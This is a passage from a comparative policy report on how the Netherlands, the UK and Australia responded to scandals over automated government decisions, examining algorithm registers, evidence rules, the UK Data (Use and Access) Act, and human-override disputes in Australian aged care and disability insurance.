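The Dutch had already begun to give officials that power. The July 2020 law that set up compensation also allowed officials to make exceptions in cases of hardship. On July 2, 2026, the lower house passed a broader bill on social security enforcement (Eerste Kamer, 2026), which then went to the upper house. According to *Wet handhaving sociale zekerheid*, a summary by the legislation tracker BILL, the bill gives agencies more room to issue warnings and take individual circumstances into account, and it protects people from having to repay benefits in some cases.

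These changes make the rules less harsh and give officials a form of override. But the override is for departing from a harsh rule, whether or not software was involved, and the changes do not require an agency to have a person decide.

Reform of the General Administrative Law Act has gone more slowly. The government published a draft bill for consultation. In a June 2026 letter, the interior ministry told parliament that agencies' assessments and other responses had given it reason to revise important parts of the bill and introduce it in stages (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2026). The member of parliament who reviewed the inquiry's recommendations complained that the bill was years overdue, though it was at least in the coalition agreement.

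The same reform might include rules on automated decisions. Internetconsultatie.nl's *Reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Algemene wet bestuursrecht*, a government discussion paper that accompanied the consultation, identified the risk of discrimination and the risk that nobody can reconstruct which rules or facts led to a decision. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties reported on the responses in July 2025. The act currently has no provisions specifically for algorithmic decisions. A paper submitted to the Eerste Kamer argues that legislators cannot leave the matter to judges, partly because if the law does not mention an algorithm, nobody may know that an agency is using it.

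### A register that agencies can still ignore

The algorithm register is the clearest case of a general measure that resulted from the benefits affair. It began with a motion that Jesse Klaver, leader of the green party GroenLinks, introduced during parliament's proceedings on the scandal. The register opened in 2022, and agencies publish descriptions of their algorithms in it.

The Algorithm Register grew from 675 descriptions at the start of 2025 to about 1,000 that September, according to another of the interior ministry's letters to parliament, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). By June 5, 2026, it held 1,450 descriptions and 513 organizations had joined, according to the register's *Dashboard* (2026). But coverage is uneven. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions and Rotterdam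 28, while Gouda and Amstelveen had not joined.

No statute requires agencies to register their algorithms. Computable reported that a large majority of the lower house voted for a motion to require registration of new high-risk algorithms in central government and to test them against human rights. Dutch motions do not bind the government, and in the September 2025 letter the state secretary for digital affairs wrote that a legal duty was not, or not yet, appropriate. He preferred to develop common standards that auditors could check. Departments had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025.

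The organizations at the center of the scandal were not among the quickest to register their algorithms. In 2025 the finance ministry planned to register the Tax Administration's algorithms that year and those of the separate benefits service only in 2026, according to a letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. A copy on berthub.eu shows that the Tax Administration had put 84 algorithms in its second-highest category and had dealt with 39 of them.

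Registration may help people find out that a system exists. If the Tax Administration had published a full account of its risk model in 2013, a journalist or lawyer might have noticed that it used citizenship as an indicator. But registration doesn't prevent a system from making decisions without human involvement, or require an agency to give anyone the power to override it.

Two members of parliament have gone further by drafting a bill on risk profiling. According to the explanatory text on Internetconsultatie.nl, it would prescribe a standard scientific method for testing whether an algorithm may discriminate. Such a test could reveal patterns that reviews of individual cases miss.

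### When the Dutch regulator requires a person

The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the Tax Administration €2.75 million in 2021 for how it handled nationality data in the benefits affair, and €3.7 million in 2022 for an unlawful blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Since 2023 a department of the authority has coordinated the supervision of algorithms that threaten fundamental rights. The authority placed the Tax Administration under special supervision in 2024, and in November 2026 the government sent parliament the authority's report on the first two and a half years. The covering letter, in 1848.nl's *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026), calls the report sharp and says it gives a clear picture of where the Tax Administration now stands.

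The authority has also come closer than any other Dutch official body to demanding human review. Its advice of October 10, 2024, summarized in answers to parliamentary questions published by the Tweede Kamer, covers software that selects people for checks. Under this advice, an agency may use such software without a specific law if the result only helps it decide whether to ask questions or gather information, if any consequences for the person follow only after "meaningful human intervention", and if some further conditions are met. The selection then falls outside the ban on solely automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

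An agency must therefore have a person deal with each case before anything happens to the citizen, unless a law permits it to decide automatically. This makes human authority the default, though it rests on the regulator's reading of a 2016 European rule, not on a new Dutch statute.

According to the Tax Administration, a person checked each file before the agency stopped an allowance. But officials could not see why the risk model had given a file a high score. If such a check counts as "meaningful" intervention, the advice would not have prevented much of the harm in the benefits affair.

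A checklist for assessing bills is more specific. It is attached to a parliamentary paper published on Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publications website. One question is whether a person can always step in and correct errors in the data. Another is whether agencies have enough discretion to depart from the automated outcome when the facts call for it. These questions cover both review and override, but whoever drafts or examines a bill can answer "no" and proceed.

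### Student grants and welfare checks in Rotterdam

Another Dutch scandal was already under way while parliament was debating the childcare benefits affair. Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant. From 2012, DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a risk profile to find students who might be lying about their address. The profile scored students on their type of education, their age and the distance between their home and their parents' home. Staff then chose whom to investigate from those with high scores, and inspectors visited the homes of those chosen.

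Although the profile did not use ethnicity, students with a migration background were much more likely to be checked because they more often had the characteristics that earned points, such as attending vocational college. Journalists revealed the pattern in June 2023, and the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, stopped use of the profile. In 2024, an external investigation confirmed the indirect discrimination and Dijkgraaf apologized. That November, the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

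The city of Rotterdam trained a model on its past investigations of welfare recipients and used it to choose whom to investigate next. The city stopped using the model in 2021. In 2023, reporters who had obtained the code found that the model gave higher risk scores to single mothers, among others.

Neither program would have passed a fairness test like the one in the draft bill, and both involved people at later stages. DUO's staff selected the students and its inspectors visited them at home, but they saw only one student at a time. These cases have kept the Dutch debate focused on discrimination and on whom the state investigates. That focus is a good reason for the country to have built a register and strengthened a data regulator, but it may also explain why who makes the final decision has received less attention.

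### A British law that cleared people by category

The sub-postmasters' main demand in Britain was to have their names cleared. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act took effect in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on May 24, 2024. It quashed convictions for offenses such as theft, fraud or false accounting, allegedly committed between 1996 and 2018 by people working in a post office that was using Horizon at the time. The Scottish Parliament passed its own version six days after the act took effect.

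No judge looked at the evidence again. Parliament had never before overturned court verdicts in this way, and many lawyers were uneasy. Ministers accepted that the act would clear some people who had stolen money, because the alternative was to leave hundreds of innocent people waiting for separate appeals. To claim compensation, people had to sign a statement that they had not committed the crime. They could then accept £600,000 or ask for an individual assessment. By June 2025 the government had paid about £1 billion to more than 7,000 people across its Horizon schemes.

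In July 2025 Wyn Williams published the first volume of the public inquiry's report, which covered the human impact and redress. It made 19 recommendations, including free legal advice for claimants, compensation for close relatives and a permanent public body to run redress schemes in future scandals. Williams left Horizon's faults and the conduct of the prosecutions to a later volume. Like the 2024 act, the first volume proposed no general rule about automated decisions.

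The act applied only to Horizon convictions and did not change how courts treat figures from other computer systems. It did not cover convictions that relied on figures from Capture, an accounting program that some branches used in the 1990s, before Horizon, so those people or their families had to go through the courts. Flinders (2026), in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, reports that in June 2026 an influential group told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe.

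### Section 69 and the presumption that replaced it

England and Wales once had a stricter rule for computer evidence. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party could rely on a document produced by a computer only if it showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault could not have affected the document. The party also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking the document was inaccurate because someone had misused the computer.

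In 1997 the Law Commission, the official body that reviews English law, recommended repealing the section without replacing it. According to the Law Gazette, the commission concluded that the section "serves no useful purpose". It reasoned that most computer errors were either obvious or the result of data entry errors. Parliament repealed the section in a 1999 act, effective from 2000, just as the Post Office was installing Horizon.

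The courts then returned to an older presumption that machines work correctly. If the defense shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was reliable.

The difficulty is raising that first doubt. Suppose the Post Office had prosecuted the sub-postmaster at Dalmellington, whose screen recorded an £8,000 transfer four times. He could have told the court that he had moved the cash only once, but the prosecution would have had a printout showing otherwise. He would have needed Fujitsu's records of the same fault elsewhere to cast doubt on the printout, and the Post Office controlled access to them. The Law Commission had also not worried about this kind of error, which was neither obvious nor caused by someone typing a wrong figure.

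Restoring section 69 would not necessarily have protected the sub-postmasters, because courts had made its test easy to pass. In one case from the early 1990s, the highest court accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working properly. The Fujitsu engineer who kept quiet in the Horizon trials about known faults could presumably have given the same assurance. The section was also still in force in the 1990s, when the Post Office prosecuted people on the basis of Capture.

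On January 21, 2025, the UK Ministry of Justice asked for views on whether to change the presumption. Its paper, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), summed up the current law as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. The ministry also asked how hard the presumption was to rebut, how other countries certify software, and whether there were enough qualified experts to testify about it. Responses were due by April 15.

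The ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of automated fraud detection. It wanted to leave out evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs, because digital material now appears in so many criminal cases. The line is hard to draw, as the ministry also wanted to exclude breathalyzer readouts, even though a breathalyzer calculates its result.

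PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, proposed the term "software-generated digital evidence" and a hierarchy from rule-based systems to complex AI. It considers both section 69 and the presumption out of date. It notes that police and prosecutors now use software to identify suspects and draft witness statements, and that some of these systems produce probabilities rather than records. A test of whether the computer was "working properly" is of little use for a face-matching system that works as designed and is still wrong in a known share of cases.

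The ministry noted that requiring prosecutors to prove every device was working could slow down cases, according to Gazette.ie's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. In its press release, the UK government blamed the Horizon convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said no change to the presumption can stop people misleading a court. But it also accepted that a change could help defendants question computer evidence and put more of the burden on whoever supplies it.

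Keir Starmer's government promised a summary of the responses "in due course" but left office in 2026 without publishing one. By September its successor had not published one either. The presumption that helped to convict the sub-postmasters was still law then, more than two years after Parliament quashed their convictions.

Disclosure is also becoming more automated. Law360's *AI Disclosure Reforms May Shift UK Fraud Fight Tactics* describes reforms that give prosecutors AI tools for this work, and experts expect the reforms to lead to new disputes with defense lawyers. The tools could find an error log that a tired investigator would miss, but if they miss one, prosecutors could become more confident that it doesn't exist.

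People already have the final say in a criminal trial, because magistrates or a jury decide whether to convict. But the presumption that computers work correctly requires them to trust the machine until the defendant produces a reason not to, which comes close to making automation bias a rule of evidence. Replacing the presumption would make human authority in court more effective without creating a general right to a human decision outside court.

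### The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

While the ministry was considering the presumption, Parliament was relaxing the rules on automated decisions elsewhere. The United Kingdom had kept Article 22 after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025 and replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D from February 2026.

Article 22 bans significant automated decisions by default, with listed exceptions, whereas the new rules generally allow them with safeguards. The stricter approach still applies to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as a person's health, ethnicity or religion. Income and employment records are not in that category, so a British agency could let software calculate a debt like Anna's from her tax record, provided it had an ordinary legal basis for using the data.

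The organization must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so an agency cannot avoid the safeguards by having a clerk click "approve" without reviewing the decision. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

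Supporters of the act argued that the old Article 22 was so unclear that organizations avoided automation even where it was harmless and would have given people faster answers. In their view, having a way to get a bad decision corrected matters more to the person affected than whether a human made it. The new rules are also firmer than Article 22 in one respect, because they include human intervention among the safeguards even where a statute authorizes the automated decision.

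Critics such as the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organization, objected that the act shifts the work of catching errors onto the people affected. Most people in the Robodebt pilot did not respond to the first letter, and a right to human intervention would have done little for people who never asked for it. Human intervention also comes after the decision, so a household may have to find or borrow the money while it waits for a reviewer.

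The act did not change the presumption of computer reliability, although some members of the House of Lords had tried to use the bill to change it. Since 2024 central government departments have had to publish records of their significant algorithmic tools, but, as in the Netherlands, government policy rather than statute requires this.

### Scoring the two countries

The table applies the six signs of a norm only to the human-authority norm, so a country can score poorly on a sign even if it made large changes in response to its scandal.

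| Sign | Netherlands | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attention | Yes, though mostly to discrimination and harsh rules | Partly; mostly to false evidence and dishonesty |
| 2. Redress for victims | Yes, with long delays in additional damages | Yes, including mass quashing of convictions |
| 3. General rules | Partly: the regulator requires meaningful human intervention in some cases; the main bills are unfinished | Mixed: a statutory right to human intervention on request, but more freedom to automate |
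| 4. Compliance when it is costly | No clear case | No clear case |
| 5. Violators who feel bound to justify themselves | Some evidence | Some evidence |
| 6. Sanctions | Fines and refunds, but for misuse of data and discrimination | None for leaving a person out of a decision |

The Dutch redress operation is weak evidence of the fourth sign. The benefits service keeps paying people to work through a large backlog, even while courts fine it for being late, but it isn't turning down a cheaper alternative, because nobody has software that could put a value on a lost home or a damaged childhood. A better test would be an ordinary benefits agency that could safely automate a routine but serious decision and chose not to.

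The evidence for the fifth sign consists mostly of assurances. In 2025 Parliament gave the British welfare department new powers to have banks flag accounts that may not meet the rules for benefits. Ministers repeatedly promised that a member of staff, not software, would decide whether anyone had done wrong. They evidently thought a fully automated accusation would be hard to defend, which may be a sign of an emerging norm. The promise was also easy to make, because it left open how long the staff member would have for each case.

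The case of the Dutch students comes closest to showing the sixth sign. The government repaid them as a group without first establishing who had been living with their parents, so it presumably repaid some who had broken the rules. Decisions were therefore reversed even if their results were correct, as the test with Anna requires. But the government repaid the students because the selection had been discriminatory, and people had been making the final decisions all along.

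## What Australia promised and what it automated next

Of the inquiries into the three scandals, Australia's Royal Commission most directly blamed the removal of people from decisions. Its recommendations on automation were weaker than that finding, and the government had not legislated them by December 2026. Meanwhile, no general rule required agencies to leave people in charge of automated systems for unemployment benefits, aged care and disability support, so these systems were a test of whether agencies would do so anyway.

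### Two recommendations to consider reform

The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper, reprints both of the Royal Commission's recommendations on automation. In recommendation 17.1, Catherine Holmes wrote that the Commonwealth, meaning the federal government, "should consider legislative reform to introduce a consistent legal framework" in which automated services can operate. Where agencies automate decisions, three conditions should hold:

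- People affected by a decision should have "a clear path" to seek review.
- Departmental websites should tell people that the department uses automated decision-making, and explain in plain language how it works.
- Business rules and algorithms should be available so that independent experts can examine them.

In recommendation 17.2, Holmes said the Commonwealth should consider setting up or expanding a body with the power to "monitor and audit" automated decision-making. The body would examine the technical side of these processes and their effects on fairness, bias and ease of use.

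Both recommendations are only that the government "consider" a reform, and neither requires a person in every decision. They come closest to human authority in the path to review, which has some value in Australia because a tribunal that reviews a decision on its merits can usually replace it. But people with Robodebts already had that path, and their victories at the tribunal did not stop the department from producing new debts. Published algorithms and an auditing body would have done more to prevent new debts, because outsiders could then have examined the formula instead of one debt at a time.

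In November 2023 the government accepted, or accepted in principle, all 56 recommendations (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Government Response*, 2023). Counts of 57 include Holmes's closing observation about the secrecy of Cabinet documents, which the government declined to act on. Acceptance "in principle" meant the government shared a recommendation's aim but had another way to reach it, or wanted to think further. The government promised a legal framework for automated decisions that would also preserve the speed and savings of automation.

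The government also promised to tackle the concealment that had kept Robodebt going, by strengthening the Ombudsman's powers and putting officials under a legal duty when they respond to investigations. It also replaced the tribunal. The new one opened in October 2024 and has a panel for cases that raise issues of wide significance, which should make it harder for an agency to lose hundreds of cases without anybody noticing.

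The Attorney-General's Department did not publish its consultation paper on the framework until November 2024, a year after the government's response. The paper traces automated decisions in federal law to 2001, when Parliament allowed the head of the welfare department to arrange for computer programs to make social security decisions. The Attorney-General's Department found 46 statutes with such provisions. Some only permit an agency to automate, while others add safeguards. Permission to automate could not have made Robodebt lawful, because software must follow the same law as an official when it makes a decision.

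The Attorney-General's Department warned in its paper that software may apply fixed criteria inflexibly to decisions that call for discretion, and that staff may lose their skills and come to rely on the machine. It left the existing provisions in operation while work on the framework continued, and postponed recommendation 17.2 until that work was further along.

iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that in July 2026 the government named automated decision-making as one of five AI safety priorities and assigned the Attorney-General to lead the development of a framework. The Attorney-General's department had said 20 months earlier that it was leading that work.

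Parliament did impose one narrower duty. A 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act requires organizations to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in automated decisions that significantly affect people. The requirement takes effect on December 10, 2026.

### Compensation and the corruption findings

The government went further on redress. After the Royal Commission's hearings showed how much officials knew, members of the class action went back to court for more compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million, and a court approved the settlement in June 2026.

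The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings in March 2026, including that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Dutch and British scandals had largely lacked this form of accountability, but it concerns deception. Removing compliance officers from the process was a policy choice, and an anti-corruption body has no reason to call a policy corrupt just because it takes people out of decisions.

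### Welfare penalties: the law changed and the software did not

People on unemployment benefits in Australia have to attend appointments and look for work. The Targeted Compliance Framework, which the conservative Coalition government introduced before it lost office in 2022, monitors whether they do. People who repeatedly fail to meet these requirements can lose their payments.

In 2022 Parliament changed the law on one kind of cancellation so that when someone failed to meet the requirements, an official had to consider whether to cancel the payment, instead of canceling it automatically. Suppose a man misses his appointments because he is sleeping in his car and cannot charge his phone. Under the amended law, an official could learn this and decide not to cancel his payment. But nobody changed the software, which went on canceling payments automatically.

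Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, reported on the error in August 2025. He found 964 automatic cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024 and said they had probably had a "catastrophic impact" on vulnerable people, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025). Welfare advocates coined the nickname in that headline. Anderson's central finding was that the cancellations were not lawful, according to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments*. The International Ombudsman Institute's *AUSTRALIA* describes them as made without considering the job seeker's circumstances.

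This case affected far fewer people than Robodebt, but it bears more directly on human authority. Robodebt's debts were usually unlawful because there was no proper evidence that people owed the money. Many of these 964 people may really have missed their appointments, but cancelling their payments was still unlawful because the law required an official to exercise judgment and none had. That resembles the test in which Anna, the cleaner with the rent allowance, really does owe her 3,800 euros. But here a statute already required the judgment, so the finding can be explained without a wider norm.

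According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025), the agencies accepted all seven of Anderson's recommendations, which included dealing with inappropriate automation and correcting automated errors quickly. Anderson published a second report that December. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations accepted the recommendations that applied to it and noted that it shared responsibility for some of them with Services Australia. After a pause, penalties resumed in October 2026, before the government had produced its general framework for automated decisions.

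Giving officials discretion on paper had little effect here because it was never built into the software. Whoever writes a rule about human authority also has to make sure the software pauses until an official decides.

### Aged care: assessors who could not change the answer

Older Australians who need help at home can receive government funding for it through the Support at Home program. An assessor visits, asks about the person's health and daily life, and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm turns the answers into a funding classification, and another sets the person's priority for a place in the program.

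When the tool became mandatory in November 2025, the health department stopped assessors from overriding its classifications. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* reports concern among providers and assessors that assessors could not override even badly wrong classifications.

Suppose an assessor visits Joan, who is 86 and has fallen twice since her last assessment. The assessor thinks she needs more help, but the tool gives her a lower classification than her current one. According to iTnews, this happened in many cases where people had asked for a new assessment because their health was getting worse. The assessor's work then goes to a delegate, the official who formally approves it, but neither of them can change the result.

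In response to the early complaints, the department told The Medical Republic that it was "not aware" of anyone using AI for these assessments and had no plans to introduce it. That may well be accurate, but a fixed formula that nobody can override leaves Joan's assessor as powerless as a learned model would. The department also attributed wrong results to the people who entered the answers. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, responded that the department had "missed the point", according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*.

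By April 2026 families, assessors and advocacy groups had made hundreds of complaints, and the Ombudsman began to investigate them. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports that he was not directly investigating the algorithm at that stage, and that critics found this distinction close to absurd. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) calls human oversight, transparency and review essential to protecting older people.

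A Senate inquiry later heard that the department had received 834 requests for internal review since November. The department says more than 200,000 assessments were completed in 2024–25. If assessors continued at roughly that pace, the requests came to about one percent of assessments or less. A low rate is weak evidence that the tool works well, because frail people often do not complain.

### Five versions of an override

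The government first tried to fix the problem while still letting the algorithm decide the outcome. It let assessors reopen a completed assessment and amend the answers. Kathy Eagar, a professor and one of the tool's best-known critics, called this "a potential workaround that creates extra inefficiencies", according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. The government then added an escalation pathway for complex cases, but assessors could still change only the information entered into the system, according to Aged Care Guide. The Older Persons Advocacy Network welcomed the pathway as sensible and asked for a clear way to appeal.

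Changing an algorithm's inputs is a poor substitute for changing its result. If Joan can dress herself but risks falling whenever she does, an assessor who wants her to have more help may be tempted to record that she can't dress herself. The false record would give her a better classification, but the department would lose the information it needs to find out what the algorithm is getting wrong.

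Senators Anne Ruston of the Coalition, Penny Allman-Payne of the Greens and David Pocock, an independent, wanted a stronger rule. They got a bill through the Senate that would require the tool to "support, not replace" assessors' professional judgment. Labor holds a majority in the lower house, so the bill could not become law without the government's agreement. Ruston had been the minister for social services when the Coalition abandoned Robodebt in 2019.

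The government responded with a narrower change, announcing that a person could intervene when an assessment was clearly incorrect. Ageing Australia, which represents providers and had sent the government more than 150 examples, welcomed the plan. Its chief executive, Tom Symondson, said that a machine or algorithm should not have "the final say" on how much support older people receive. Under the plan, the head of the department, whose title in aged care law is System Governor, would have the final say. Parliament passed the narrower change in October 2026.

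On October 26 the Ombudsman published his own report. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, he found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He recommended a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when the system's result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, which in official language falls short of accepting it, and pointed to its escalation process.

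| Version | Who could act | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Rule from November 2025 | Assessor | The answers, during the assessment |
| Reopening and escalation | Assessor | The answers, afterwards; the algorithm still decides the funding |
| Senate bill | Assessor | The tool would have to support their judgment, not replace it |
| Government's route, expected from January 2027 | System Governor | The result, in exceptional cases |
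| Ombudsman's recommendation | Delegate | The result, if clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests |

The government's route creates a legally binding human override in a system that had none. But it gives that power to the System Governor rather than to the person who met Joan. If thousands of cases a year turn out to be doubtful, the System Governor's staff will have to decide them from the file, much as Centrelink's reviewers did.

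The Ombudsman also found that the department had complied with neither of the Royal Commission's two recommendations. It had not properly explained how answers produced results, and no body was auditing the system. He said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department made it more transparent. He welcomed the information about the classification algorithm that the department had published on October 6, but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

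### The case for a standard answer

The department defends a binding algorithm by arguing that aged care money is limited and that standard assessments share it out consistently and fairly. If every assessor could raise a classification, two people with the same needs might receive different amounts depending on who visited them. Families who argue well would gain the most. More support for Joan can also mean a longer wait for somebody whose assessor was stricter.

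The Attorney-General's Department makes this argument more generally. Federal law is complicated and changes often, staff come and go, and people under pressure make mistakes. Well-designed software can treat similar cases identically and leave out irrelevant considerations. For some decisions, such as approving low-risk noise certificates for drones, hardly anyone would want to wait for an official. The experiments on reviewers also support part of the argument, since people often override correct advice and may let through errors that fit a stereotype.

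But consistency helps only if the algorithm measures the right things. If it gives too little weight to falls, it will do so for everyone like Joan. The department's evidence that the tool measures need well is 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023 and the 2024–25 assessments, which it used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct, so neither side has established how often they are wrong.

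The department could also allow overrides and still control them by requiring written reasons, publishing how often each assessment organization departs from the algorithm, and investigating those that do so unusually often. It would then learn from each disagreement. Limited funds are a better argument for these controls than for forbidding assessors to disagree.

### Disability insurance: software that exercises discretion

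The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which Parliament created in 2013, pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), its costs have since grown at a rate nobody foresaw, and unchecked growth would put the scheme's future at risk. The government introduced a bill to restrain that growth in May 2026, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026). The May budget forecast savings of $37.8 billion over four years, according to SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026).

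The bill also allowed computer systems to make "evaluative determinations". iTnews, drawing on the bill's explanatory memorandum, defines these as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming a state of mind. The last item has a legal purpose, because many Australian statutes let an official act only if the official is "satisfied" of something. In 2018 a majority of the Full Federal Court held that a letter produced from a computer template was not a decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of making one. The taxpayer, Pintarich, had believed that the letter forgave the interest on his tax debt. A law that lets software form a state of mind removes this obstacle to automated decisions, and with it one of the few parts of Australian law that rested, almost by accident, on the assumption that a decision needs a person.

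Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that the bill would let the minister automate decisions that ordinarily depend on human judgment, and that automated NDIS decisions would be harder to challenge. He found this especially worrying where basic rights were at stake.

The government describes the power more modestly in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), where automation is for "some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments". The two descriptions may be compatible, because even paying an invoice can involve a small judgment, such as whether a taxi ride counts as transport that the person's plan covers. But the definition covers much more than invoices, and only the government's intention to use the power sparingly keeps it small.

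Amendments in July and August added safeguards. The agency that runs the scheme, the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA), must publish details of certain automated arrangements on its website at least seven days before they begin. This partly meets the Royal Commission's second condition, but seven days is very little time for an outside expert to find a fault. An independent reviewer will examine the changes in 2029 and must consider people's rights to review and appeal, though the list of required topics does not mention automation.

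The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists the August changes. None would narrow the power to automate judgments, but they include debt rules that look like a response to Robodebt. The NDIA must tell a person that a debt exists and why. A participant then has 28 days to respond, and a provider has 14. After that, the agency must tell them whether it will recover the money and explain how and why it decided. People without the required records can offer other evidence, and the limit for waiving a debt rises from $200 to $500.

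Another safeguard protects people who don't respond, whose silence Robodebt treated as acceptance. Before the NDIA suspends the plan of someone it can't reach, it must try at least five times by the person's preferred means of contact, with three to four months between the first attempt and the last. Attempts made while the person is in hospital or homeless do not count. But if the agency does not answer a request for an early reassessment within 90 days, the law treats the request as refused, even if neither an official nor a computer has made a decision. The person can then seek a review.

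Participants still carry part of the burden of proof. According to NDIS (2026), they must keep records for three years and may have to repay money if they can't show that they used it correctly. But the law now specifies in advance what they must keep, whereas DHS asked for old payslips that people had no reason to save.

Parliament passed the bill on August 19 despite the comparison with Robodebt, and it is now in force as Act No. 66 of 2026 (Federal Register of Legislation, *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act*, 2026). *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reported denials about automation and about the role of Palantir, an American data-analysis company, and noted that dozens of politicians had missed the vote. SBS News reported support for the bill from the Coalition, whose senator Ruston was campaigning to restore human judgment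 in aged care.

### What agencies disclose, and a bill for all of them

A person can ask for a human decision only if they know that a computer made the first one. In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner published a review of the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. According to iTnews, four agencies disclosed that they used automated decision-making but were unclear about how, nine mentioned it without confirming that they used it, and the remaining ten did neither. None of the 23, reportedly including the tax office and Services Australia, had published a policy or guidelines on automated decision-making.

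The audit directly checked the Royal Commission condition that was cheapest to meet. An agency can put a plain explanation on its website without a new law and for very little money. Two and a half years after Holmes reported, most of these agencies had not done so. Some may not have been using their power to automate, but the public could not tell which.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament from Western Australia, introduced a bill on September 7, 2026, that would set one standard for the whole federal government. Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) lists the bill's main parts: openness about where agencies use automated decision-making, mandatory human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a fast right to review. More than 80 percent of the people she surveyed were uncomfortable with automated government decisions about them, but her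 consultation drew on more than 760 of her own constituents and so reflects opinion in one district.

Chaney presents the bill as "finally legislating what the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended". That is fair for openness and review, but Holmes never recommended a human override. Chaney uses the authority of a respected report on an unlawful debt scheme to support a demand the report does not make, as a norm entrepreneur might be expected to do. Her argument against waiting for the next scandal is also about more than accuracy, since she objects that an algorithm "had the final say" on older people's funding for most of a year.

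Her bill, like the Senate's aged care bill, needs the votes of a government that is preparing its own framework. She has called the government's aged care change damage control because it covers only one program and only results that are "clearly incorrect".

### Was the lesson forgotten, or did Robodebt raise the price?

Some officials had not forgotten Robodebt's lessons when the government adopted automated discretion in the NDIS law. The Attorney-General's Department had published a warning in 2024 about the danger of automating discretionary decisions, but no law required other officials to act on it. The health department also took away the assessors' override, exactly two years after ministers accepted the Royal Commission's recommendations.

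On the other reading, Robodebt has made it politically riskier to remove human judgment. The best evidence is that the government changed course faster in aged care. It gave up averaging 40 months after the Robodebt website opened in July 2016, whereas a law allowing some human override in aged care came 11 months after the mandatory tool. Critics could cite Robodebt instead of explaining from scratch why a computer's answer might be wrong. The Ombudsman's approach also changed. The 2017 report by Anderson's predecessor left out the question of legality. In 2026 Anderson's office used the Royal Commission's recommendations as a standard and reported publicly that a department had failed to meet it.

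The government may have retreated quickly in aged care for other reasons, since many voters have an elderly parent and the government did not control the Senate. If the absence of human judgment had moved politicians, the case of the 964 job seekers should have alarmed them at least as much, because the software had ignored a discretion that Parliament expressly created. Instead, the agencies promised improvements and the penalties later resumed. In disability insurance, where the government hoped to save $37.8 billion, critics won notices, waiting periods and a review, but the power to automate judgments remained.

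The second reading therefore seems closer to the truth, but only partly. Robodebt has made it riskier to run a system that visibly harms people the public likes, but it has not made agencies ask permission before building one. The clearest lasting lesson, which appears in the NDIS debt rules, is that agencies should give reasons, wait for an answer and not treat silence as consent. That is narrower than a norm of human authority. In DeLeo and colleagues' terms, it is instrumental learning about how to raise a debt. Social learning has so far been confined mostly to the Senate, the Ombudsman and a few independents.

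### Scoring Australia

| Sign | Australia |
|---|---|
| 1. Attention | Yes; Parliament, the Ombudsman and the press have treated the lack of an override as a problem in itself |
| 2. Redress for victims | Yes; refunds, canceled debts and two rounds of compensation |
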